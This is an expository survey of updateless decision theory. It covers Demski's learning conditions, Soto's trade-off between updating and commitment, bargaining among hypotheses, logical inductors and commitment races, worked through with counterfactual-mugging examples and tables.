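
If ε is 1/2, she refuses whenever the reward is more than $4,950. If ε is one in a million, a reward of $5 billion is enough to make her refuse. By now she knows that she is on Earth and will never meet a lizard, but she doesn't use this knowledge to change ε, so she will still refuse Omega in a thousand years.

The lizards, like No-mega, reward people who would have refused Omega. But Alice had never thought of No-mega, whereas she had the lizards in mind from the start, so awareness growth cannot remove their influence on her decision.

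Theorists often suggest a very broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and favours those with short programs. Such a prior gives some weight to many strange worlds, and Demski concluded that an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably end up obeying random commands from imaginary lizards. The agent could avoid this by starting with a narrow prior, but then it could not learn much, because evidence never raises a probability of zero.

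A commenter objected that there may also be anti-lizards, who punish whatever the lizards reward, and that the two might cancel out. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case. He still doubted that everything would cancel, and expected many situations in which an agent with a broad prior responds more to other possible worlds than to what it knows about its own. This weaker claim is plausible, because the two would have to cancel almost exactly. If lizards and anti-lizards each offer $10 billion, and their probabilities are two in a million and one in a million, the lizards' offer is still worth $10,000 more in expectation, which exceeds the value of Omega's offer.

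### Two conditions for learning

Call the agent's original prior P₀. Updating it on the first piece of evidence gives P₁, updating that on the next piece gives P₂, and so on. Demski states two conditions that an agent might meet:

- **Learning-UDT:** for each n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) keeps growing without limit.

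To satisfy Learning-UDT, Alice must eventually do what is best by all of these distributions at once, including P₀. She therefore remains updateless in the end, and the condition restricts which priors she can start with. She can't meet it in the weekly mugging, for example, because by P₀ she should pay every week, but by any distribution that takes the toss into account she should never pay. She can meet the condition only if her prior gives little importance to games in which what happens on one side of an old coin toss depends forever on what she does on the other.

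Eventual Learning changes the decision theory instead. Suppose Alice always uses a prior that includes all her evidence from more than a year ago and nothing more recent. In the weekly mugging, she pays for a year, losing $5,200, and then stops because the toss has become old evidence. She also stops caring about lizards once she has known for a year that she is on Earth. But if Omega tosses a new coin each week, she goes on paying. She has learned from older evidence that Omega is honest and that its coins are fair, but this week's toss is too recent to count, so she still gives each side a probability of 1/2.

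Demski wants an agent to learn to pay in this last case, and he has a slow rate of learning in mind. The delay is essential because without it, when f(t) = t, Alice is an updateful agent who never pays Omega, though she still satisfies Eventual Learning.

He calls Learning-UDT a "maybe-desirable property" and says he is not necessarily endorsing Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. He uses both conditions to show that an agent following UDT can fail to learn, even though applying the theory to a problem assumes that the agent has learned which problem it faces. He leaves open whether some rich prior would let an ordinary UDT agent learn in this way and still pay in counterfactual muggings.

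An imaginary opponent in Demski's essay objects to both conditions. The opponent argues that Alice is dynamically inconsistent if she follows Eventual Learning. Under P₀, she loses $4,950 in expectation for each week after she stops paying Omega, so at time 0 she would want to bind herself to keep paying. If she meets Learning-UDT by starting with a prior that gives such games little weight, she has to explain why reality contains so few of them, or she is deluding herself.

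Demski concedes for the sake of argument that weekly muggings and Lizard World are possible. He compares ignoring them to learning theory's assumption that the environment contains no traps, or mistakes that nobody can undo. A hiker who never tastes an unfamiliar berry will never poison herself, but she also won't learn which berries are good. Theorists assume there are no traps because they could prove little about learning otherwise. That is a good reason to use the assumption in a theory, but it doesn't give the hiker any reason to believe that unfamiliar berries are safe.

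On consistency, he answered that nobody had yet shown that UDT agents would choose not to modify themselves either. He and his colleagues have since proved theorems to that effect, but those theorems hold the prior fixed, so they don't show whether Alice should trust it. The opponent insists that a UDT agent passes up what is best on Earth only when it has a good reason, such as the lizards' reward. Demski replies that a reason the agent finds in its prior may not be a good one. This is their main disagreement. If 1/2 was the right probability for Lizard World, Alice should refuse Omega and would be wrong to follow Eventual Learning, but if it was a mistake, she loses money for no good reason by refusing.

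### An agent unsure which prior is right

In the central argument, Demski imagines researchers who know exactly what people value and can build an AI system that follows UDT with any prior they like. The opponent recommends the human prior, because a system with a broader prior would sacrifice things people care about for the sake of worlds they don't believe in, and one whose prior already included too much information would refuse bargains that people would have endorsed.

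But nobody can write down the human prior. Suppose the researchers have narrowed it to two candidates, A and B. They can't tell which is right, though the AI will be able to. If A is right, an AI that gives both candidates equal weight forever will cause a catastrophe, because B is so bad. The opponent agrees that the AI should find out which prior is right and then use only that one.

Demski thinks that people, like the AI, are still working out which prior they endorse, so they should let their prior change as they find out. On this view, Alice can be updateless about how a coin landed and still learn which prior was the right one.

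The opponent replies that an agent cannot prefer another prior to its own. He cites Ben Levinstein's result that an agent that rates possible beliefs by how useful they would be for its later decisions tends to rate its own highest. Demski answers that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. Alice may well think a bookmaker's probabilities for tonight's races are better than hers, as long as she doesn't know what they are.

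According to the opponent, she can treat the bookmaker's probabilities as evidence, as the reflection principle allows, without changing her prior. Demski points out that she would then need an opinion about every set of probabilities the bookmaker might have, which could be more than her mind can hold. But he doesn't want to rely on this objection, because it would make open-mindedness a shortcut for limited agents and leave ordinary UDT as the ideal. He thinks the question of which prior is correct has to be answered even in the ideal case.

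He accepts that a "correct" prior sounds odd to someone who thinks probability is subjective. On that view no coin is really fair, because it will land one way or the other, and "fifty-fifty" only describes someone's ignorance. Yet anyone who sets up the counterfactual mugging assumes that 1/2 is the right probability for Alice to use. Demski regards a toss as fair if it fits naturally into a long series that seems to settle near half heads and has no other pattern he can exploit. This test suits coins better than Lizard World, because nobody has a series of births from which to estimate the chance of being born there.

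Clifton is sympathetic to a principle that generalizes Demski's idea. Under this principle, an agent should maximize its best estimate of the expected utilities that an ideal version of itself would calculate. If Alice thinks the ideal agent is updateless, she should estimate the expected utility it would assign to each policy using its prior. Anything that improves her estimate of that prior can then change her policy. As Clifton says, it is very unclear how to form such estimates.

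### Would a better prior be enough?

One commenter doubted that Lizard World is a special problem for UDT. A Bayesian may avoid apples all her life if she strongly believes that God will reward her for this after death and do nothing before then. An agent with a reasonable prior would give such gods, and presumably such lizards, little weight.

Demski thought this an important point but replied that an updateful agent has more ways to recover. Evidence can lower its probability for the apple-hating god, a preference for simple hypotheses may keep that probability low in the first place, and designers can correct its estimates of how good various outcomes would be. He argued that none of these would free an updateless agent from the lizards. Evidence makes no difference to the prior by which it judges its policies, and neither do corrections to its estimates of value. A preference for simplicity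 may not help much either. Lizards who reward refusals in every world have a short description, because it doesn't have to mention Earth. (Demski was less sure about this last point. If there is a limit to how much utility an agent can receive, lizards who reward its behaviour in many worlds have less to offer for what it does on Earth.)

The same commenter thought these problems had more to do with philosophy than with learning, and Demski agreed that the two are very close. Even if the question is philosophical, Alice needs a rule that lets her act on her answer. Suppose she reflects for a year and concludes that lizards never deserved a probability of 1/2. If she must keep judging policies by the prior she held before she reflected, she will keep refusing Omega. Clifton would allow her to revise her prior on these grounds.

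### Puppies, rainbows and nosy neighbours

The commenter cousin_it thought that ordinary UDT already handled the choice between two candidate priors. In his example, one envelope contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000. A long calculation would show which is which. A UDT agent with enough time does the calculation, learns the answer without changing its prior, and opens the envelope with $100. If it doesn't have enough time, it opens neither, because opening one at random has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10,000 = −$4,950.

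He is right about cases like this one, where the agent's response to one observation has no effect elsewhere. Alice can likewise plan to dare if a reliable survey shows that 1% of predictors are crazy, and to swerve when dared if it shows that 40% are. An updateless agent can use most ordinary evidence in this way.

Demski replied with a case where a response can matter elsewhere. An AI thinks puppies and rainbows are equally likely to be the thing worth making, and it will find out which before it acts. If the answer is rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. If the answer is puppies, filling the universe with puppies is worth 90, because they are harder to make, and filling it with rainbows is worth nothing. The middle column of the table gives the expected utility of each policy.

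| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever matters in the actual world | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

So far cousin_it is right, because the best policy is to find out what matters and make it. The last column changes one assumption, so that if the rainbow hypothesis is true, rainbows are valuable in both the rainbow world and the puppy world, and likewise for puppies. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100. Matching the world is still worth ½ × 90 + ½ × 100 = 95, because under each hypothesis only one of the two worlds contains the right thing. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that it is in the puppy world. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours".

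The result depends on how nosy the hypotheses are. Suppose each gives the other world a fraction λ of the weight it gives its own. Always making rainbows is then worth 50 × (1 + λ). With puppies worth 90 and rainbows worth 100, matching is worth 95, so the AI ignores what it learns only if λ is above 0.9. If puppies were worth only 10, matching would be worth 55, and a λ above 0.1 would be enough. The AI is therefore at most risk of ignoring evidence when far more value is at stake under one hypothesis than under the other.

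Cousin_it wondered whether nosy hypotheses make sense. In his envelope example, one would be that the left envelope contains $100 even in the world where the right envelope does. Demski answered that values can cover more than the actual world. For example, someone might care about what certain mathematical computations contain, and some of those computations could be good models of a world that isn't actual. Lizard World is a similar case for probability, since what happens there depends on what Alice would do on Earth.

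He added that his argument doesn't require nosy hypotheses to make sense. He objects that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which an agent will find hard to remove without learning. If nosy hypotheses always made sense, that could be an argument against him, because an AI that makes rainbows in the puppy world would be doing the same thing as an agent who pays Omega. So the table alone can't show that UDT goes wrong, because UDT goes wrong only if the rainbow hypothesis didn't deserve a probability of 1/2.

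### Bargaining between the two sides of a coin

Demski credits Scott Garrabrant and a writer called Diffractor with another way to limit the power of strange possibilities. In this approach, each hypothesis in the prior has a representative, and the representatives negotiate over the agent's policy. The policy they agree on still maximizes expected utility for some set of weights, but the weights depend on the negotiation, so even the two sides of a fair coin might get unequal weights.

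To illustrate this, Demski gives the agent $500 and has Omega approach it five times about the same coin. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of its final wealth if the coin lands heads and its final wealth if it lands tails, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

| Payments | Wealth if the coin favours the agent | Wealth if it doesn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
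| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. If it had maximized its average wealth, it would have paid all five times and had an even chance of ending up with nothing.

Maximizing this product amounts to maximizing the average logarithm of wealth, which is how a Kelly bettor decides how much to stake. A gambler who instead maximizes expected wealth stakes everything on each favourable bet and will probably lose it all eventually. Soto sees a similar weakness in updatelessness. An agent that commits itself based on its prior is making a large bet that the prior is right, so agents who update may survive longer. He adds, however, that updating agents may lose most of their resources to opponents who exploit them.

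The bargaining example has a gap that Demski partly acknowledges. Its product is calculated as if each side would get $0 if the negotiation failed. But if nobody agrees to pay Omega, each side keeps its $500. Compared with that outcome, the losing side has nothing to gain from any payment, so its representative would veto the first one. Demski says that in a counterfactual mugging the side that benefits has nothing to offer the side that pays. He imagines the payments as part of some larger bargain, but hasn't worked out what it would contain.

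He also asks whether a fair bargain would give little to "greedy" hypotheses such as Lizard World, in which a great deal depends on what the agent does elsewhere. This might be a better way to handle Lizard World than waiting until the evidence against it is old. But it would not explain why repetition matters, because the agent would be just as reluctant to make one payment of $500 as to make the last of five payments of $100. Demski agreed in the discussion that the bargaining idea has nothing to do with repetition.

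### Soto's trade-off

Soto thinks every such proposal faces the same trade-off. An agent can use a piece of information to act better in the world it is actually in, or ignore it to cooperate with the versions of itself for whom things turned out differently. When Alice pays Omega, she gives up $100 to cooperate with the Alice for whom the coin landed the other way.

The trade-off would be easy to manage if she could foresee every use of the information. Suppose she knows the result of the toss will matter only twice, once when Omega asks her for money and once when a quiz host asks her how the coin landed. She can plan to ignore the result with Omega and use it with the host. Soto discusses a similar example and observes that agents are usually unaware of which situations they will face or how a given fact will help them. They have to decide in much broader terms which information to act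 on.

Soto argues that Alice can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use. If her later decision depends on what she has learned, other people can influence her through that knowledge, so she has already lost the benefit of ignoring it. Otherwise, she is simply being updateless.

Soto describes an endless range of theories between the two extremes, each of which tells the agent to update on some information and ignore the rest. For example, Alice learns that she is on Earth and that the coin went against her. The table shows what she does if Lizard World had a prior probability of 1/2 and the lizards offer $10,000.

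| Updates on being on Earth? | Updates on the coin? | Reply to Omega |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | refuses |
| yes | no | pays |
| no | yes | refuses |
| no | no | refuses |

An agent that updates on everything refuses to pay, and so does one that updates on nothing. The only agent that pays is one that accepts it is on Earth but ignores the coin, which is the behaviour Demski was hoping for.

The table also illustrates why Soto says these theories form a lattice rather than a single scale. An agent that ignores only the coin is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only which world it is in. But for any two agents in the table, there is one that ignores everything that either ignores, and one that ignores only what both ignore. To choose a place in this ordering, Alice has to consider each piece of information separately. Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness does not remove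 the trade-off and helps mainly as a way to explore which partial commitments look safe given what people know now.

A commenter on Demski's essay made a similar point about repeated problems. If Alice meets the same problem five times, she can use the information sometimes and ignore it other times, but each time she still gives up one benefit for the other. Demski saw no conflict with his view. He wanted an agent to accept Omega's offer a limited number of times, to get some of the gains without sacrificing too much in one outcome of the coin flip. The commenter thought researchers would learn more by studying the priors and environment people actually have. Demski answered that the main lessons of simplified theories often still hold under more realistic assumptions, just as Newton's theory of gravity still gives nearly the right answer in most practical cases.

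### Where to draw the line

Macé and colleagues have a principled reason to revise a prior after awareness growth, which is that the discovery discredits the prior. But a prior can also be discredited without the discovery of a new possibility. Suppose Alice gave lizards a probability of 1/2 because of a comic she read as a child, and later realizes that the comic was no reason to believe in them. She can't defend that 1/2, just as she can't defend her old certainty that every predictor was normal, so it would be arbitrary to let her correct only one of these mistakes.

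The reason does not apply to the coin, because in the hundredth week of the mugging Alice can still say that 1/2 was the right probability before the toss. If she accepts updatelessness at all, she should keep paying. So Demski's two cases have different answers, at least if the prior about the lizards was a mistake.

Eventual Learning gives the same answer in both cases because it depends on how old the evidence is, which seems the wrong test. Suppose that a fair coin decided whether Alice would live on Earth or in Lizard World, and that the lizards would have rewarded her for refusing Omega. Then 1/2 was the right probability, and she should keep refusing however long she has lived on Earth. She should stop only if she concludes that she ought to have given the lizards less weight from the start.

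One practical reason to revise the prior only after awareness growth is that Alice can easily persuade herself, with a rival's help, that a prior was unreasonable once it starts to cost her money. If she revises whenever she comes to think this, the rival may need only a clever argument. Under the narrower rule, he must at least come up with a possibility she had not considered.

The wider line is also harder to apply, because surprising evidence often makes people question their priors. Suppose Alice gave crazy predictors a probability of 0.01 and then meets 40 of them in her first hundred games. Her estimate may have been careless, or it may have been sensible but wrong. To tell which, she has to ask whether she could have justified 0.01 with what she knew at time 0. The evidence may influence her answer without her noticing, just as the dare could when she tried to keep it out of her prior.

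The narrow line is therefore a useful safeguard, especially for an agent with clever rivals, but the reason for revising the prior also applies beyond it. An agent who adopts the line will sometimes have to act on a probability she knows was a mistake.

### When values change

Soto remarks that updating is rather like a change in what an agent wants. Before the coin toss, Alice cares about what happens under both outcomes, and afterwards she cares about only one. An agent that resists updating should presumably also resist a simple change of taste. UDT does require a utility function that stays the same whatever the agent observes.

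The test for priors also applies to values. Suppose that at twenty Alice pledges a tenth of her future income to an opera house, and at forty opera bores her. She made no mistake at twenty, because she loved opera and the pledge served what she cared about then. An updateless Alice keeps paying, just as she pays after the coin goes against her. Suppose instead she realizes that she never cared about opera and had only mistaken her friends' enthusiasm for her own. In that case, she was wrong about her values at twenty, and she has the same reason to reconsider the pledge as she had to correct her probability for lizards.

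Some discoveries also require an agent to add to its values. If Alice conceives of an outcome she had never imagined, she must decide how good it would have been as well as how likely. She didn't have to do this in the game of Chicken, because she already knew what a crash was. Adding to her values in this way doesn't overrule any of her earlier preferences, so an open-minded agent can accept the addition along with the new possibility.

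Even a real change of values may leave an agent with a reason to honour the old ones. Suppose one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only lollipops. They are equally likely to be in a world where paperclips are easy to make and lollipops are hard, or in one where the reverse is true. Each can make 100 of the easy thing or 10 of the hard one. Before they know which world they are in, the paperclip-maker expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 100 = 55 paperclips if each agent makes only what it wants. If they agree that both will always make the easy thing, it expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 200 = 100, and the lollipop-maker gains just as much. An updateless paperclip-maker keeps this agreement even after it learns that lollipops are the easy thing to make.

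An AI that makes rainbows in the puppy world could be keeping a bargain of this kind with the version of itself that would have valued rainbows. This makes sense if there was a real chance it would end up with those values. But if its makers always wanted puppies, and rainbows were only a bad guess about what they wanted, there is no other party to the bargain and the AI should make puppies.

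## Discoveries made by reasoning

Alice can also discover a possibility by thinking, without seeing or hearing anything new. The main theories of rational choice don't allow for this. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that these theories assume logical omniscience, which means that an agent facing a decision can carry out every relevant computation. A real agent works out many consequences of its beliefs late or never, and it may think of a new question and its answer at the same moment.

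### A mugging that turns on a proof

A defender of open-minded updatelessness described such a case in reply to Kokotajlo. Omega plays the counterfactual mugging with a mathematical claim instead of a coin, and Alice learns the claim's proof at the moment she first thinks of the claim.

For example, let the claim be that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, is not prime. If the claim is true, Omega asks for $10. If it is false, Omega gives $100 to anyone who would have paid had it been true. Omega then shows Alice that the number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, and she checks the multiplication. Let c be the probability she should have given the claim at time 0. Paying is worth

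c × (−$10) + (1 − c) × $100 = $100 − $110c

so she should pay if c is below 10/11, or about 0.91.

Under the open-minded rule, she takes the claim into account but not its proof. It is hard to say what c should then be. One answer is 1, because a perfect reasoner would have known the claim all along. If c is 1, she refuses in this mugging and in every other of its kind.

To get a lower value, she has to imagine having done only part of the reasoning. About one number in 46 of this size is prime, so before any calculation c is about 0.98 and she refuses. If she had divided the number by every number from 2 to 1,000 and found no divisor, the usual estimates would have put c at about 0.73, and she would pay. If she had continued until she found the factors, she would refuse. Her reply depends on how long she should have thought at time 0, which the rule doesn't specify.

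The defender agreed that nobody knows how to set such priors, but thought every decision theory that needs probabilities for mathematical claims has this problem. That is true, but an open-minded agent meets the problem more often, because it has to set a new prior whenever it thinks of another claim, while a closed-minded agent sets its prior once.

### Early beliefs and late ones

Alice might instead rely on the beliefs she had when she had hardly begun to think. Demski and colleagues explain why such beliefs deserve little trust. They start from logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and others published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

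The method works like a betting market. A ticket on a statement pays $1 if a theorem prover eventually proves the statement, and the ticket's price, between $0 and $1, serves as the statement's probability. The traders are simple programs that look for patterns. If tickets on "this digit of pi is a 7" kept selling for $0.50, a trader that had noticed that about one digit in ten is a 7 could keep selling them at a profit forever. The prices must be set so that no easily computed trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

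This requirement constrains prices only in the long run. A trader who exploits bad prices for a while makes only a limited profit, so the early prices can be almost anything. Two logical inductors could both meet the standard even if one started with a price of 0.2 for the claim about 2⁶⁷ − 1 and the other with 0.95. The first would commit to paying Omega and the second to refusing. Demski and colleagues call the judgements made in such an early state "basically arbitrary".

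A commitment made on that basis has little authority, even for someone who thinks that acts should be judged from time 0. An inductor cannot justify its probability of 0.2 the way Alice can justify the 1/2 she assigned to a coin toss.

The agent could commit later, when its beliefs are better, but by then it may know the answer. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* shows how this happens with a related method that assigns higher probability to strings of digits with short descriptions. The digits of pi have a very short description, while a string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it has a longer one, because the description must also specify the departure. Given enough digits of pi, a powerful inductor therefore assigns nearly all its probability to the correct later digits, and almost none to a world where one of them is different.

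*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise in which the agent runs a logical inductor briefly, uses it to choose a policy, and lets the policy determine how to use the results of a longer run. After a minute's thought, for instance, Alice might decide to pay Omega regardless of what she later calculates, and to use her calculations for everything else. According to the essay, this handles several problems that seem to require logical updatelessness, or updatelessness about the results of one's own reasoning. But the essay expresses doubt that the compromise will yield the insights expected of a real solution. The agent also has to decide how long the first run should be. If it is too short, the choice of policy is arbitrary, and if it is too long, the inductor may already have settled the questions the agent wanted to stay uncertain about.

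### Is a calculation an observation?

Alice could avoid the difficulty by ignoring observations but always acting on the results of her reasoning. A commenter favoured this rule in a discussion with Soto. Alice would still pay Omega after a coin toss, and she would never have a reason to avoid thinking. She would lose money in muggings that depend on mathematical claims, but the commenter didn't expect these to be common and preferred the loss to the problems that logical updatelessness creates.

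Soto's first objection, which he took from the philosopher W. V. Quine, was that the line between observation and reasoning isn't sharp. If Alice multiplies the two factors on a pocket calculator, she learns a fact of arithmetic by looking at a screen. If she multiplies them on paper, she relies on marks of ink, and if a mathematician tells her the product, she relies on testimony. Anyone who calls the paper calculation reasoning and the mathematician's answer evidence has to accept that her reply to Omega depends on who did the multiplication.

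The commenter saw no fuzziness here. A designer can specify an agent that ignores its sensor input when choosing a policy and acts on whatever it computes internally. This rule is usable for a machine with a clear boundary. But if a rival sends the machine a proof, the machine can check it internally, and the result then counts as the machine's own reasoning. This would give the rival some control over what the machine acts on.

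### A coin of unknown bias

Demski and colleagues look for a better rule in a version of the counterfactual mugging where the coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely. Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration, then once officially. It asks Alice for $10 if the official toss lands heads and may pay her $100 if it lands tails. Alice has to decide whether to use what she learned from the demonstration.

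In one variant, Omega predicts what she would do after the demonstration she saw. If h is the probability of heads given that demonstration, paying is worth $100 − $110h, so she should pay only if h is below 10/11. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, n heads in n tosses make h equal to (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads in a row, h is 9/10 and she pays. After nine she is indifferent, and after ten h is 11/12 and she refuses.

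In the other variant, Omega averages over all the demonstrations she might have seen. If the official toss lands tails, it pays the $100 with a probability equal to her overall probability of paying. Suppose she plans to refuse only after ten heads in ten tosses, which has a prior probability of 1/11. She saves $10 if the official toss is heads too. That whole sequence has a probability of 1/12, so she saves about $0.83 on average. But her overall probability of paying falls by 1/11, which loses her

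½ × 1/11 × $100 ≈ $4.55

She would also lose by refusing after any other demonstration, because she would save at most $10 times the demonstration's probability and give up $50 times that probability. So she should always pay.

Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent should ignore information only where the predictor ignores it. Otherwise the agent can act as though it had updated, because its response to one observation has no effect in cases where it observes something else. Updateless and updateful agents agree about an ordinary urn for the same reason.

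*Doubts about Updatelessness*, an earlier essay based on a discussion with Demski, reaches much the same conclusion with two bits. Omega pays $2 if the main bit is 1 and Alice would have given it $1 had the bit been 0. Before the game, she may look at a second bit, which matches the main one three times in four. If she pays regardless of the second bit, she can expect

½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50

If she looks and is willing to pay only when the second bit is 1, she can expect

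½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1) = $0.625

She does better by looking, provided that Omega leaves the second bit as it is when it imagines the main one coming out differently.

This suggests that Alice should set c using all the reasoning that would stay the same when Omega imagines that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. If her failure to find a divisor up to 1,000 stays the same and only the factors disappear, c is 0.73 and she pays. She would no longer have to ask how long she should have thought at time 0. She could also replace most of her arbitrary early beliefs with later ones, which is what Demski and colleagues hope for. This test is better than Eventual Learning because it depends on what the predictor does, not on how old the information is.

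### What would have to stay the same

Demski and colleagues have not yet found a way to extend the lesson to reasoning. One obstacle is that mathematical facts don't vary independently. If a coin had landed the other way, the rest of the world could have been much the same. But if 2⁶⁷ − 1 were prime, the two factors would have a different product, so at least one small step in the multiplication would come out differently. Alice relies on the same small steps whenever she calculates anything. *Doubts about Updatelessness* notes that if Omega lies about one mathematical fact, it has to tell more lies, until it is lying about all of mathematics.

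Omega could instead alter only the calculations it recognizes as relevant, but then its prediction depends on how the agent thinks. Suppose a distant digit of pi is 1, and Omega rewards agents who would have paid if it had been 0. Two agents know the digit and plan to pay only if Omega names a digit that conflicts with their own calculation. To predict them, Omega runs each agent's program with the digit altered. In the first program, Omega misses some disguised calculations, so the agent notices a conflict and pays. In the second, it alters every relevant calculation, so the agent notices no conflict and refuses. Omega therefore rewards only the first agent, even though both have the same policy.

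The essay therefore calls the problem unfair. The theorem that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself doesn't cover such problems, because it assumes that only an agent's behaviour matters. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* avoids the obstacle by assuming that someone has already found a formal system that proves what an agent would have gained by another strategy. It doesn't supply such a system, but given one, it offers a "somewhat plausible substitute" for updatelessness.

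The other obstacle is defining what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking. With the biased coin, Alice can list every sequence of tosses she might see. But what she learns by thinking includes hunches and half-finished calculations as well as proofs. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation, and a policy assigns an act to each set of beliefs the agent might come to have.

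This creates a problem of size. To compare policies, the agent needs a probability for each of those possible sets of beliefs, but a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many statements at any time. If it has prices for a thousand statements, a statement listing all those prices is far longer than any of the thousand, so it has no price.

Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished remedy by Sam Eisenstat, which adds rules for statements too long to have a market price. If the inductor supposes it will hold certain beliefs tomorrow, it must give every statement the probability that those beliefs assign. A statement's probability today must also equal the average of its possible probabilities tomorrow, weighted by the inductor's probability for each one. The inductor's changes in belief then count as Bayesian updates, and its possible beliefs can serve as observations.

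An inductor that gives a claim probability 0.6 today might think it equally likely to give it 0.3 or 0.9 tomorrow, since these average to 0.6. But the rules also allow a stranger expectation, in which the inductor is certain that none of its probabilities will ever change. Any change would then be something it had given probability zero, like the dare that Alice was sure no predictor would make. Demski and colleagues conclude that the rules are incomplete. They conjecture that UDT 1.0 could work for reasoning if the inductor met further conditions. One of these, which Soto suggested, is that if an inductor believes something about all numbers, it should believe it about each particular number, even in statements too long for the market.

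Soto and Demski had already tried to build a theory of this kind in 2023. *Martín Soto CV* lists a technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, with Demski and Alex Appel as co-authors. Demski and colleagues report that Demski and Soto found extra conditions under which logical inductors could support a version of UDT, but that it wasn't a very good version and the work didn't lead to a proof that such an agent would choose not to modify itself. Soto says the framework still had a free parameter, namely which results the agent should act on. An agent that uses the theory therefore has to make the choice that logical updatelessness was meant to settle.

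### Uncertainty about what logic already settles

Standard Bayesian theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so Alice's c would equal 1 as soon as she understood the claim. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) defends a version of the theory that permits uncertainty about logic. A student who has just learned to use truth tables isn't irrational if she doubts a complicated tautology before she has drawn its table.

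Following the philosopher Ian Hacking, Pettigrew considers the worlds that are possible for a particular person, meaning those she hasn't yet ruled out by observing, reasoning or any other kind of thought. The person's probabilities are irrational if they would make her accept bets that lose money in all of these worlds. Proofs and observations both remove worlds from those she considers possible, so Pettigrew's theory doesn't need the distinction that Soto doubts.

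Updateless decision theory can also handle a claim that arrives together with its proof. When Alice first considers whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, each world on her list splits into one where it is prime and one where it isn't. The proof that it isn't prime then removes the worlds where it is. She can still ask what probabilities would have been appropriate for the list before the proof shortened it, even if she never had time to assign them.

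But the theory places few limits on those probabilities. If Alice sees no connection between the new claim and anything else she believes, any c from 0 to 1 is allowed. Connections she has already worked out narrow the range. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.6 to "this number has a divisor between 1 and a billion", and realizes that such a number can't be prime. Then c must be at least 0.6. It could still be above or below 10/11, so the theory doesn't tell her whether to pay.

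Pettigrew uses a theorem by I. J. Good to determine when a person ought to reason further. Suppose someone offers Alice a ticket for $6 that pays $10 if the number isn't prime, and her c is 0.5. Without calculating, she declines, since the ticket is worth $5 to her. If she calculates first, she buys it only when it will pay, so her expected gain is ½ × $4 = $2. She should do the calculation if it costs her less than $2. Pettigrew can therefore criticize people who neglect easy reasoning without demanding that they know all of mathematics. His criterion also suggests a standard for c: Alice could use the probability she would have reached at time 0 if she had done all the reasoning that was worth its cost.

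The theorem assumes, however, that her payoff depends only on her choice and the facts. In Omega's game it also depends on what Omega predicts. If c is 0.5, an agent that will ignore the result of a calculation when Omega asks for money has an expected payoff of $45. An agent that will act on the result has an expected payoff of zero, because it refuses to pay when the claim is true, and Omega foresees this and gives it nothing when the claim is false. Pettigrew concludes that an agent that could reason without spending time or effort ought to be logically omniscient. An updateless agent could accept this and still decide which parts of its knowledge to act on.

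### Races between agents who only think

Kokotajlo had reasoning in mind when he first wrote about commitment races. After talking to Demski, he had realized that updateless agents would still race to make commitments, because they aren't logically omniscient and have to build up their hypotheses and make their priors coherent over time. Even if they ignore every observation, they can influence one another through what each works out about the others.

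Suppose Alice and another driver are about to play Chicken. Each has a copy of the other's program, and neither can see the other's move. The other driver thinks for one second and commits to driving straight. Alice thinks for an hour and works out from his program that he has committed, and if she acts on this, she swerves. He gained by stopping early, because with more thought he might have discovered that she had committed. Each therefore has a reason to stop thinking before the other does, but if both commit after a second, they crash. Demski has described two updateless agents in this position as racing to make the least informed decision.

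If every agent acted on all its calculations, as the commenter proposed, none of them would be afraid to think. Soto's second objection was that some agents may not follow this rule, because they can gain from those who do. He thought it possible but not very likely that all superintelligent agents would settle on the rule, since they may start with different priors and make some commitments early.

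Defenders of open-minded updatelessness replied to Kokotajlo that the approach is partly meant for agents who have to build up their hypotheses gradually. When an open-minded Alice proves that the other driver has committed, she gives way only if such a commitment was probable enough before her proof.

But to find that probability, she has to decide how much of her own reasoning to leave out, just as she did with the claim about 2⁶⁷ − 1. Her estimate after one second of thought is close to arbitrary, while the one after an hour already takes the proof into account. Kokotajlo found reconstructing a prior "fishy" and doubted that evidence and reasoning are as distinct as it requires. Macé and colleagues would like agents to make commitments they can revise if they discover better principles for setting priors over mathematical claims, but concede that there may be no such principles.
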